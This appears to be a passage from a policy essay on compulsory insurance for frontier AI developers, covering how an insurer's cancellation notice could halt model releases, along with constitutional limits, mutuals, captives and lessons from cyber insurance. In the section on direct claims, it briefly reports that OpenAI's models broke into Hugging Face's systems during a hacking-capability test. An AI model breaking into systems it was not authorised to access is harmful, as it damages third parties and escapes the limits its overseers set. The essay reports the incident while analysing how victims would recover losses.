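Stopping new releases is the least disruptive option, because few people depend on a model that is not yet available. The design therefore stops new releases first and the sale of access later. It counts extensive internal use of a new model as a release, because a developer that lost its permission could otherwise still run the model throughout its own business. The state laws already require developers to assess the risks of internal use and send officials summaries of those assessments, normally every three months.

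The insurer sends its notice to the developer and the public authority on the same day, and the notice period starts when the authority receives the notice. The authority immediately publishes the date the certificate will end. It keeps the insurer's reason confidential, because the reason might describe a security weakness that attackers could use.

After 30 days, the developer can no longer release new models. After 90 days, it can no longer sell access to existing ones, and the insurer's liability for new harm ends. A developer might rush out a model before the first deadline, so during those 30 days it can release one only if it has followed the last framework its insurer accepted and has told the authority so in writing. The state laws already forbid materially false statements about compliance with a framework.

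Deciding who pays for harm that originated before the insurance ended is harder for AI developers than for ships, because the start of a spill is usually obvious, while a model's output may lead to harm months later. Suppose a model on a developer's servers gives a criminal dangerous instructions on 10 May, the insurance ends on 11 June, and the attack takes place in November. By then the developer may have another insurer or none. Under this design, the company that insured the developer on 10 May pays, because the model produced the instructions on that date. If thieves steal a model's weights, the insurer on the date of the theft pays.

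Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then run those models for years without the developer's knowledge. For these models, the design makes the insurer at the time of publication responsible for the next five years and does not let it cancel. Some insurers would presumably refuse to cover such releases, so this rule could in practice restrict open publication.

### A dropped test

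Suppose a developer's framework requires an outside laboratory to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer's insurer accepted this framework on 1 January 2028 and made compliance with it a condition of the policy. On 1 March the developer removes the test from the framework, which lets it release its next model on 20 April instead of 25 May. It expects the extra five weeks to be worth $50 million.

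| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer deletes the test and informs its insurer |
| 13 March | The authority and the developer receive the insurer's notice, which gives the deletion as the reason |
| 31 March | State law's deadline for publishing the new framework and a justification |
| 12 April | The developer's permission to release new models ends |
| 20 April | The developer's planned release date |
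| 11 June | The developer's permission to sell existing models ends, and so does the insurer's liability for new harm |

State law alone would not stop this release, because it allows the developer to delete the test from its framework. Even if the developer kept the test in the framework and skipped it, the maximum penalties for a first violation in all three states would total $3 million, compared with a gain of $50 million.

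The insurer can object only if the policy refers to the 1 January version of the developer's framework and requires the insurer's consent to any change that weakens it. If the policy instead requires the developer to follow its framework "as amended", the deleted test no longer applies and the developer has not breached the policy.

If the wording is right, the developer could restore the test on 25 March. The insurer would then rescind its notice, the certificate would continue without a gap, and the developer could release the model in late May if it passed. Refusing to restore the test would gain the developer nothing, because it would lose its permission eight days before the planned release. After 11 June it would also lose the income from its existing models, which is about $42 million a month for a company that earns $500 million a year from them.

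The developer can instead find a new insurer by 12 April, but whether it can then skip the test depends on what the law requires every policy to include.

| Condition that the law requires in every policy | Result if the developer changes insurer |
|---|---|
| None | The new insurer can accept the deletion, and the developer releases the model untested on 20 April |
| The developer must follow its current framework | The developer releases the model untested, because its current framework no longer includes the test |
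| The developer must follow the framework in force before the notice until the authority approves a change | The developer must run the test whichever insurer it uses |

It would be a mistake to rely on the new insurer's price to solve this. Suppose that skipping the test adds a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that does $20 billion of damage, and that the guaranty is for $1 billion:

expected damage = 1% × $20 billion = $200 million

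expected cost to the insurer = 1% × $1 billion = $10 million.

An insurer that understands the risk perfectly could charge about $10 million extra. A developer with few other assets at stake will pay this to gain $50 million, even though the release's expected damage is four times that gain. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, with the insurance limit in place of the firm's assets. An adherence condition prevents this bargain only if it is compulsory.

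The condition must also allow for improvement, since a developer may want to replace a test with a better one. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that specific rules are easier to enforce but can soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The design lets the insurer approve an equivalent or stronger test on its own, and only a change that weakens the framework needs the authority's approval.

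Even with a compulsory condition, an insurer could ignore a breach to keep a valuable customer, so the design requires it to report any breach it waives. A more serious problem is that a developer that expects strict enforcement may promise less in its framework from the start. The state laws already create this incentive by penalising broken promises without setting a minimum standard, and a cancellation rule would strengthen it. The authority would therefore need to refuse a certificate to any developer whose framework omitted basic tests.

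### Released weights and interrupted services

Unlike a ship, which a port can detain, a model's weights cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. If the developer publishes its weights on 20 April and the insurer discovers on 3 May that the laboratory falsified the test results, a cancellation notice can stop only the developer's next release and the services on its own servers.

For published weights, the rule therefore has to take effect before publication. An insurer that cannot cancel for five years has a strong reason to check the tests first, but it has little control over what the developer does later beyond threatening not to insure its next model. A foreign developer that publishes weights online may never apply for a certificate. American cloud companies could refuse to host its model, but individuals could still download it, much as a tanker can pass a coast without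 entering a port.

Cancellation would take models on the developer's own servers offline, and hospitals, businesses and software that rely on them could fail. Ninety days gives customers some time to switch, and the authority could let essential uses continue for longer under a temporary public guarantee. The ban on new releases must also exempt fixes for security flaws in existing models.

Exceptions for essential services weaken the threat against the largest developers. If half the country's hospitals use a model, its developer can be fairly confident that officials will not switch it off. A ban on new releases is more credible because it harms far fewer people, and it would still cost a developer a great deal in a fast-moving market. Even a ban on releases could go too far if insurance were unavailable. Trout, who supports compulsory insurance, says that halting AI development completely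 because nobody will insure it would be a pyrrhic victory.

### Cancellation for unrelated reasons

An insurer may cancel a developer's coverage because of a court ruling, a loss elsewhere or a decision by its reinsurers, as with the Gulf war-risk notices of March 2026. The developer cannot fix any of these by testing its models more carefully.

The design therefore allows 180 days for releases and existing services if the insurer's reason is unrelated to the developer's conduct. The shorter periods apply if the developer has weakened its framework, broken a safety condition or failed to pay. The American fuel-tank rules also set different notice periods for different cancellation reasons.

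Insurers that want to end coverage quickly would be tempted to exaggerate a minor breach. The developer could ask the authority to decide within 14 days which period applies, and an insurer that gave a false reason would remain liable for the full 180 days. Officials would therefore have to examine insurers' reasons for cancelling, which the Coast Guard can ignore.

Longer notice would not help if every insurer left the market. The government would then have to suspend the rule or become the guarantor itself, as Japan did for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Suspending the rule would leave victims without cover, while a cheap public guarantee could remove the developer's reason to be careful. The best option is probably for the authority to charge for a temporary guarantee and keep the developer's last accepted framework in force.

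### Private firms with public power

A developer that lost its permission might argue that the law had unconstitutionally made its insurer a regulator. The private nondelegation doctrine in US constitutional law limits how far the government can hand its power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry.

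*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is more encouraging for a cancellation rule. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services, and a private non-profit company prepares the figures used to set their contribution rate. The Court upheld this arrangement 6–3, reasoning that the company only advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which makes the decisions. Under FCC rules, the rate takes effect if the agency does not act within 14 days. An AI authority could similarly let an insurer's notice take effect unless the authority intervened before a deadline.

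Two older cases suggest that the form of the ban also matters. In *Cusack v. Chicago* (1917), the Court upheld a ban on billboards in residential blocks that neighbours could lift by consenting. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), it struck down a Seattle rule that let neighbours block a home for elderly poor people by withholding consent. A law that bans all uninsured developers, but lets any approved insurer lift the ban by offering cover, looks more like the Chicago rule. It is also easier to defend if a developer can choose among several insurers, because no single firm has a veto.

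A compulsory adherence condition makes the constitutional question harder. A ship's guarantor decides whether to continue a private contract, and the government responds to the lack of cover. But if the law requires the condition, an insurer that declares a breach is in effect applying a public rule. The developer then has a stronger claim to a hearing before an official who can overrule the insurer. The design provides this hearing, but each additional review makes cancellation slower and more expensive.

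### Direct enforcement by a regulator

A state could avoid these complications by enforcing safety frameworks itself. It could raise the penalties and let its regulator suspend a developer's next release after a serious breach. Illinois's audits will give officials independent evidence without relying on insurers. A state could also wait to adopt a cancellation rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

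Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin mostly with broad principles, oversee developers closely and urgently build their own expertise. They favour this partly because regulators know much less than the companies do. Insurers also know much less, and Trout acknowledges that almost all the relevant expertise is inside the AI industry. But an insurer has its own money at stake and can act on a suspicion that a regulator could not yet prove.

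Relying on insurers could also discourage governments from developing their own expertise. Trout takes this danger seriously but replies that private standards can lead to public ones. For example, insurers supported airbags and then lobbied the government to require them.

The design can hold a developer to a demanding framework only if the authority judges whether the framework is adequate, decides whether to approve changes that would weaken it, and settles disputes over notices. An authority that can do all this well could also suspend a release itself. The insurer would still complement the authority by providing a second inspector between yearly audits and a source of payment for victims.

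A state with a small AI office might prefer a simpler rule. It could require insurance for new releases, publish every cancellation and stop further releases when the cover ended, without regulating the insurer's conditions for cover. Officials would mainly need to check whether a valid guaranty existed. But a developer that wanted to drop a test could look for an insurer that did not require it.

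## Who would guarantee an AI developer and on what terms

A cancellation rule works only if some firm is willing to guarantee AI developers. As of late 2026, no insurer appears to offer a developer anything like a ship's guaranty. The leading developers have some liability cover, but far less than a catastrophe would cost, and many general insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether.

### What the leading developers hold

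*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) cites press reports from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk. No later figure appears to be public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported cover, to settle a copyright case, and is using its own funds. Other large companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for their property. But Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy, has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

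Even OpenAI's insurance might not pay for a catastrophe. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Safety frameworks exist largely to prevent such disasters. If one of today's policies contained an adherence condition, the insurer would have little reason to enforce it, because the policy would not cover most of the accidents the framework is meant to prevent.

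### The insurers' retreat

In 2026, more than 60 American insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. Regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of an accusation. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

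The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but the reason for them applies to developers too. A fault in one popular model could harm thousands of businesses at once, so an insurer cannot spread the risk by selling more policies. An insurer that covered those businesses and also guaranteed the developer could lose money on both at once, so it would probably want to cover only one or the other.

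Allen argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of American AI, but that most of them regulate by withdrawing cover, without telling customers what they could do to get it. A cancellation rule would give this withdrawal legal force, so a careful developer that nobody would insure would have to stop releasing models, just as a reckless one would.

Two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think such worries are exaggerated. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Allen replies that the cyber market took about twenty years. His paper recommends a national database of AI incidents and licensed private firms that would verify AI systems, so that insurers could judge the risk sooner. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the verification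 idea, sponsored the paper.

### The nearest thing to an adherence condition

Specialist insurers cover AI, but for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re's policy pays if a system falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla covers up to $25 million for risks including invented answers and breaches of regulations.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco insurer, comes closest to an adherence condition. It offers up to $50 million of cover, but only to customers that meet AIUC-1, its own safety and reliability standard for AI agents. Outside evaluators check these customers every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

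As a condition of insurance, AIUC-1 has an advantage over a developer's own safety framework, because an AIUC customer cannot weaken it by rewriting it. But AIUC-1 covers AI agents, not the training of frontier models, and a customer that loses its policy can still legally operate. No published policy appears to make a frontier developer's cover depend on its own safety framework, though one may exist, since these contracts are usually private.

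### The price of $300 million

After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. For $300 million, the annual premium would be:

6% × $300 million = $18 million

10% × $300 million = $30 million.

Technology companies usually pay 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit to insure against claims over their professional mistakes, so a price of 6 to 10 percent is at least twice the top of the normal range. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of their premiums in claims, so this price implies expected claims of 2.4 to 6 percent of the limit a year, or one full payout every 17 to 42 years. Insurers probably think the risk is somewhat lower than that, since part of the price compensates them for not knowing how large it is.

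Even at this price, the premium is a weak incentive. The developer in the earlier example expected to gain $50 million by dropping a biological-weapons test. If keeping the test halved a $30 million premium, it would save only $15 million.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout expects ordinary insurers to stop supplying cover if the required amount goes much past $500 million. Trout nevertheless proposes requiring about $2 billion, because developers or the government would then have to create a specialised insurer, and contrasts this with a broader and weaker mandate.

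| | Broad mandate | Trout's narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | None for critical infrastructure, or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
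| Acceptable insurers | Any, including captives | Only highly rated ones, and no pure captives |
| Expected result | Insurers compete for customers and make little effort to reduce risk | A single specialised insurer, with good reason to study and reduce the risk |

If the price stayed at 6 to 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is at most 1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 24 to 40 percent for one that earns $500 million, the threshold in the state laws. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less insurance, if the mandate covered them at all.

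Clearer liability would make cover easier to supply. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends the nuclear power model, in which only the operator is liable, without proof of fault, up to a limit. Insurers then do not also have to set aside capital for claims against the operator's suppliers and customers. The 1992 oil convention similarly concentrates claims on the registered shipowner.

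### A mutual or a forced pool

Trout would let developers form a mutual, as shipowners and nuclear operators have done. If they could not agree on one, the government would make insurance companies share the risk in a pool called a joint underwriting association.

The mutual should be cheaper, because it would return any surplus to its members. It could also borrow their engineers, whose expertise other insurers lack. Trout expects a forced pool to charge more and do less to prevent accidents, but still considers it a good second choice. The closest model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on the results.

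In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist develop the idea of a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their safety research. They argue that courts are a poor substitute because most cases end in a settlement between lawyers and nobody investigates what went wrong.

All three authors belong to AIUC, which would probably gain if AI insurance became compulsory. Trout discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that the underlying research was finished before the move to AIUC and that AIUC did not pay for it.

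A mutual with so few members would need outside money. If five developers each paid $120 million to $200 million a year, the mutual would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year. One $2 billion claim would use up two to three years of premiums, and it might come in the first year. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests catastrophe bonds and government support as well as a mutual. According to Allen, its authors include people from AIUC, other insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and they sketch a layered scheme in which private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund would pay the next layer, up to the low tens of billions.

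Investors in a catastrophe bond put up their money at the start, earn interest, and lose some or all of the principal if a specified disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for frontier AI. Their advantage under a cancellation rule is that investors normally cannot withdraw before the bond matures, whereas reinsurers can cancel at short notice, as they did in the Gulf.

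### The warning from cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which precautions worked, then reward customers for taking them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to make computer systems more secure, and that AI insurance will probably follow the same pattern.

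Cyber insurers lacked data, because companies did not have to report most attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. They also struggled to tell how secure a customer was. Most relied on questionnaires, so a company could truthfully answer that it required a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Insurers based most premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

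Competition made this worse. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe how brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep their assessments light. Lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes kept details of attacks out of the records so that plaintiffs could not use them. This made customers harder to sue without making them safer, and it deprived insurers of evidence about which precautions worked.

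An AI developer could evade an adherence condition in much the same way. It might report that an outside laboratory had tested its new model when it had given the laboratory only two days with an older version, and an insurer that relied on a questionnaire would not find out.

Trout replies that insurers can insist on a precaution even if they cannot price its effect. A premium based on a developer's size also makes rapid expansion more expensive, which helps if competition is pushing developers to release too much too soon. Trout adds that cyber insurers have priced their risks fairly well overall. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, claims came to only 32.4 percent of premiums. But Trout concedes that this is only weak evidence that insurers can tell a careful customer from a careless one.

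AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues instead that an insurer will demand accurate assessments because its own money is at stake. For example, American car insurers fund an institute that tests cars for safety. But cyber insurers settled for questionnaires even though their own money was at stake too.

The number of customers may make more difference. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, so a company with $10 million of cover pays $5,000 to $50,000 a year. A tenth of that would give the insurer $500 to $5,000 for inspection, enough for a questionnaire and perhaps a phone call. A tenth of the premium on a $300 million AI policy would be $1.8 million to $3 million, enough to pay a small team of engineers for each developer. If there were only one insurer, the developer could not switch to one with lighter inspections.

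Those engineers would also need access to unreleased models and the records of safety tests, and the insurance contract would have to give the insurer that access. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate frontier models properly, partly because developers restricted access to the strongest ones.

A cancellation rule also requires less of an insurer than accurate pricing does. The insurer only has to notice that a test is missing, not estimate how much its absence adds to the risk of a catastrophe. Noticing a missing test should be easy if the developer must report every change to its framework. Noticing that a developer ran a test badly is much harder, and Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism still applies in that case.

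They would prefer regulators to require audits and incident reports, which would also give insurers better data. Illinois's new law will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In October 2026, the Trump administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to Eastland, but it did not specify the consequences of not doing so.

### Would insurers accept direct claims?

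The P&I clubs accepted direct claims only where they trusted the cap on the amount, and AI insurers would probably want a reliable cap too.

A cap is harder to write for AI than for oil, because it is less obvious what counts as one accident. If a faulty model gives dangerous medical advice to 10,000 people over three months, that could be one incident or 10,000. A guarantor that promised $300 million per incident might have to pay it several times. Insurers would therefore want an annual limit, but the first disaster in a year might then use up the money for victims of a second.

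Insurers would also have to give up defences they now rely on. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. A guaranty like a ship's would rule out such defences against victims. The insurer would also owe money for some harm that came to light after its cover had ended, whereas Testudo, another AI specialist, sells policies that pay only for claims made while the policy is in force.

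Direct claims would matter most to victims who had no contract with the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million in computing power for community defences. By September, OpenAI had not agreed. With a guaranty, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses directly from the insurer, though it would still have had to show that OpenAI was legally responsible.

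Specialist guarantors replaced the clubs in 1994, but they could expect the clubs to pay for ordinary spills. AI developers have no such club, so a specialist would have to bear the whole loss unless the developer could pay for it.

### Developers that can insure themselves

The richest developers could pay. Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, so they would easily pass a $2 billion version of the test for self-insured ships.

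AI developers could also use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google already have captives for some of their cyber and platform risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered forming them. A captive might satisfy a loosely written mandate, but it would be very unlikely to give notice of cancellation against its owner's wishes.

Shavell's model gives little reason to make companies this rich buy outside cover. Trout would require it anyway, because competition for customers and founders' overconfidence can make even a solvent developer careless. Developers also underinvest in safety research when competitors share the benefits. Trout's other objection to self-insurance is that if the largest developers insured themselves, the rest would struggle to find cover.

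An outside policy would still be an expensive way to supervise a company that could pay its own claims. A cheaper option would be to split the guaranty by percentage, as American ship insurers may. The developer's captive could take 75 percent of a $2 billion guaranty and an outside insurer 25 percent:

25% × $2 billion = $500 million.

At 6 to 10 percent, the outside share would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, instead of $120 million to $200 million for the full amount. That share is also about as much cover as Trout thinks the market could supply. The outside insurer would need the sole right to set safety conditions and give notice. Only developers that could clearly pay the other $1.5 billion should qualify, so this arrangement would not help smaller ones find cover.

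A ban on captives would not by itself prevent self-insurance. A highly rated insurer could issue the policy and then pass nearly all the risk back to the developer's captive through reinsurance, a practice called fronting. If the insurer kept 1 percent of a $2 billion guaranty, it would have only $20 million at stake, less than it might earn in fees over a few years. The law should set a minimum share of the risk that the outside insurer must keep.

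### Would the insurer ever give notice?

Suppose one insurer covers five developers for $300 million each and charges each of them $30 million a year. Ignoring running costs, it expects to make a profit on a developer as long as the chance of a full payout is below 10 percent a year. If one developer drops a safety test and that chance rises from 3 to 4 percent, the insurer's expected profit on the policy falls from $21 million to $18 million. Cancelling the policy would eliminate that profit and cut the insurer's premium income by a fifth, so it would rather keep the customer.

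The insurer could still threaten to cancel, and the developer would have more to lose. The insurer would give up $2.5 million a month in premiums. The developer would eventually lose its income from existing models, about $42 million a month in the earlier example, and could not go to another insurer. But a developer might ignore the threat if it thought the government would keep its services running.

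The liability rule also affects the insurer's incentives. If victims have to prove negligence, courts will tend to compare a developer with the rest of the industry. Trout points out that a sole insurer could then keep claims down by keeping the whole industry's standards low. It would have good reason to enforce existing standards but less reason to support higher ones. Strict liability largely removes this problem because the insurer pays for accidents whatever the industry's standard is.

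A mutual's members would have stronger but more conflicting motives. If five members shared losses equally, a $2 billion accident at one of them would cost the other four $1.6 billion. If one member dropped a test and this raised its annual risk of such an accident by 1 percentage point, the other four's expected losses would rise by $16 million a year, so they should object. But they also compete with that member. If its suspension sent them $500 million a year in new sales, they would gain far more by suspending it than by making it safer, and they might be tempted to suspend a careful developer too. Or they might overlook the breach because each expected to want the same favour later.

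Existing mutuals provide limited guidance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout and colleagues cite the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 and that encouraged people to build in brick. Its members did not profit when a neighbour lost cover. Large American law firms do compete with one another, and many insure through mutuals. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites them in support of a plan to make frontier developers share liability for one another's accidents, which would give developers a reason to monitor each other and perhaps form a mutual. But there are so many large law firms that none gains much if another is expelled, whereas in a mutual of only five developers, the rest would gain a great deal from excluding one.

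The mutual's staff should therefore decide when to give notice, without a vote by the members. Engineers on loan from one developer should not inspect a direct competitor, or at least should not have the final say. The mutual would probably also need some protection from antitrust law, since a group of competitors would own a firm that could shut one of them out of the market.

The example of American Nuclear Insurers shows that a sole insurer can inspect its customers seriously, but not that it would shut a customer down, because nuclear plants also need a federal licence and have government inspectors.

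### If the only insurer leaves

A shipowner in good standing can usually find another guarantor, but an AI developer that loses the only insurer willing to cover it cannot replace it, however careful the developer has been. Suppose one member of the mutual causes a $2 billion disaster. The claim exhausts the mutual's funds, its reinsurers refuse to renew, and the other four developers lose their cover as well. The 180 days' notice proposed earlier for cancellations that are not the developer's fault would give them time to look for another insurer, but there might not be one.

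This is a good reason to set up the forced pool in advance as a fallback, instead of only threatening developers with it. But if the pool had to insure everyone, it could not enforce safety conditions by threatening to cancel coverage. The law could instead require it to cover any developer that paid its premiums and kept to the last framework its insurer had accepted. Those developers would keep their permission after the mutual collapsed. The pool could give notice of cancellation only to a developer that broke these terms, for example by dropping a required test, and that developer could then lose its permission.

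The pool would have to prove the breach if the developer disputed it, whereas an ordinary insurer can leave on suspicion alone. Requiring proof would give up one of the main advantages of using an insurer instead of a regulator. That is probably worthwhile when there is only one insurer, because a mistaken suspicion could otherwise close a company that had done nothing wrong. If a developer can choose among several insurers, the law can let each of them leave more freely.
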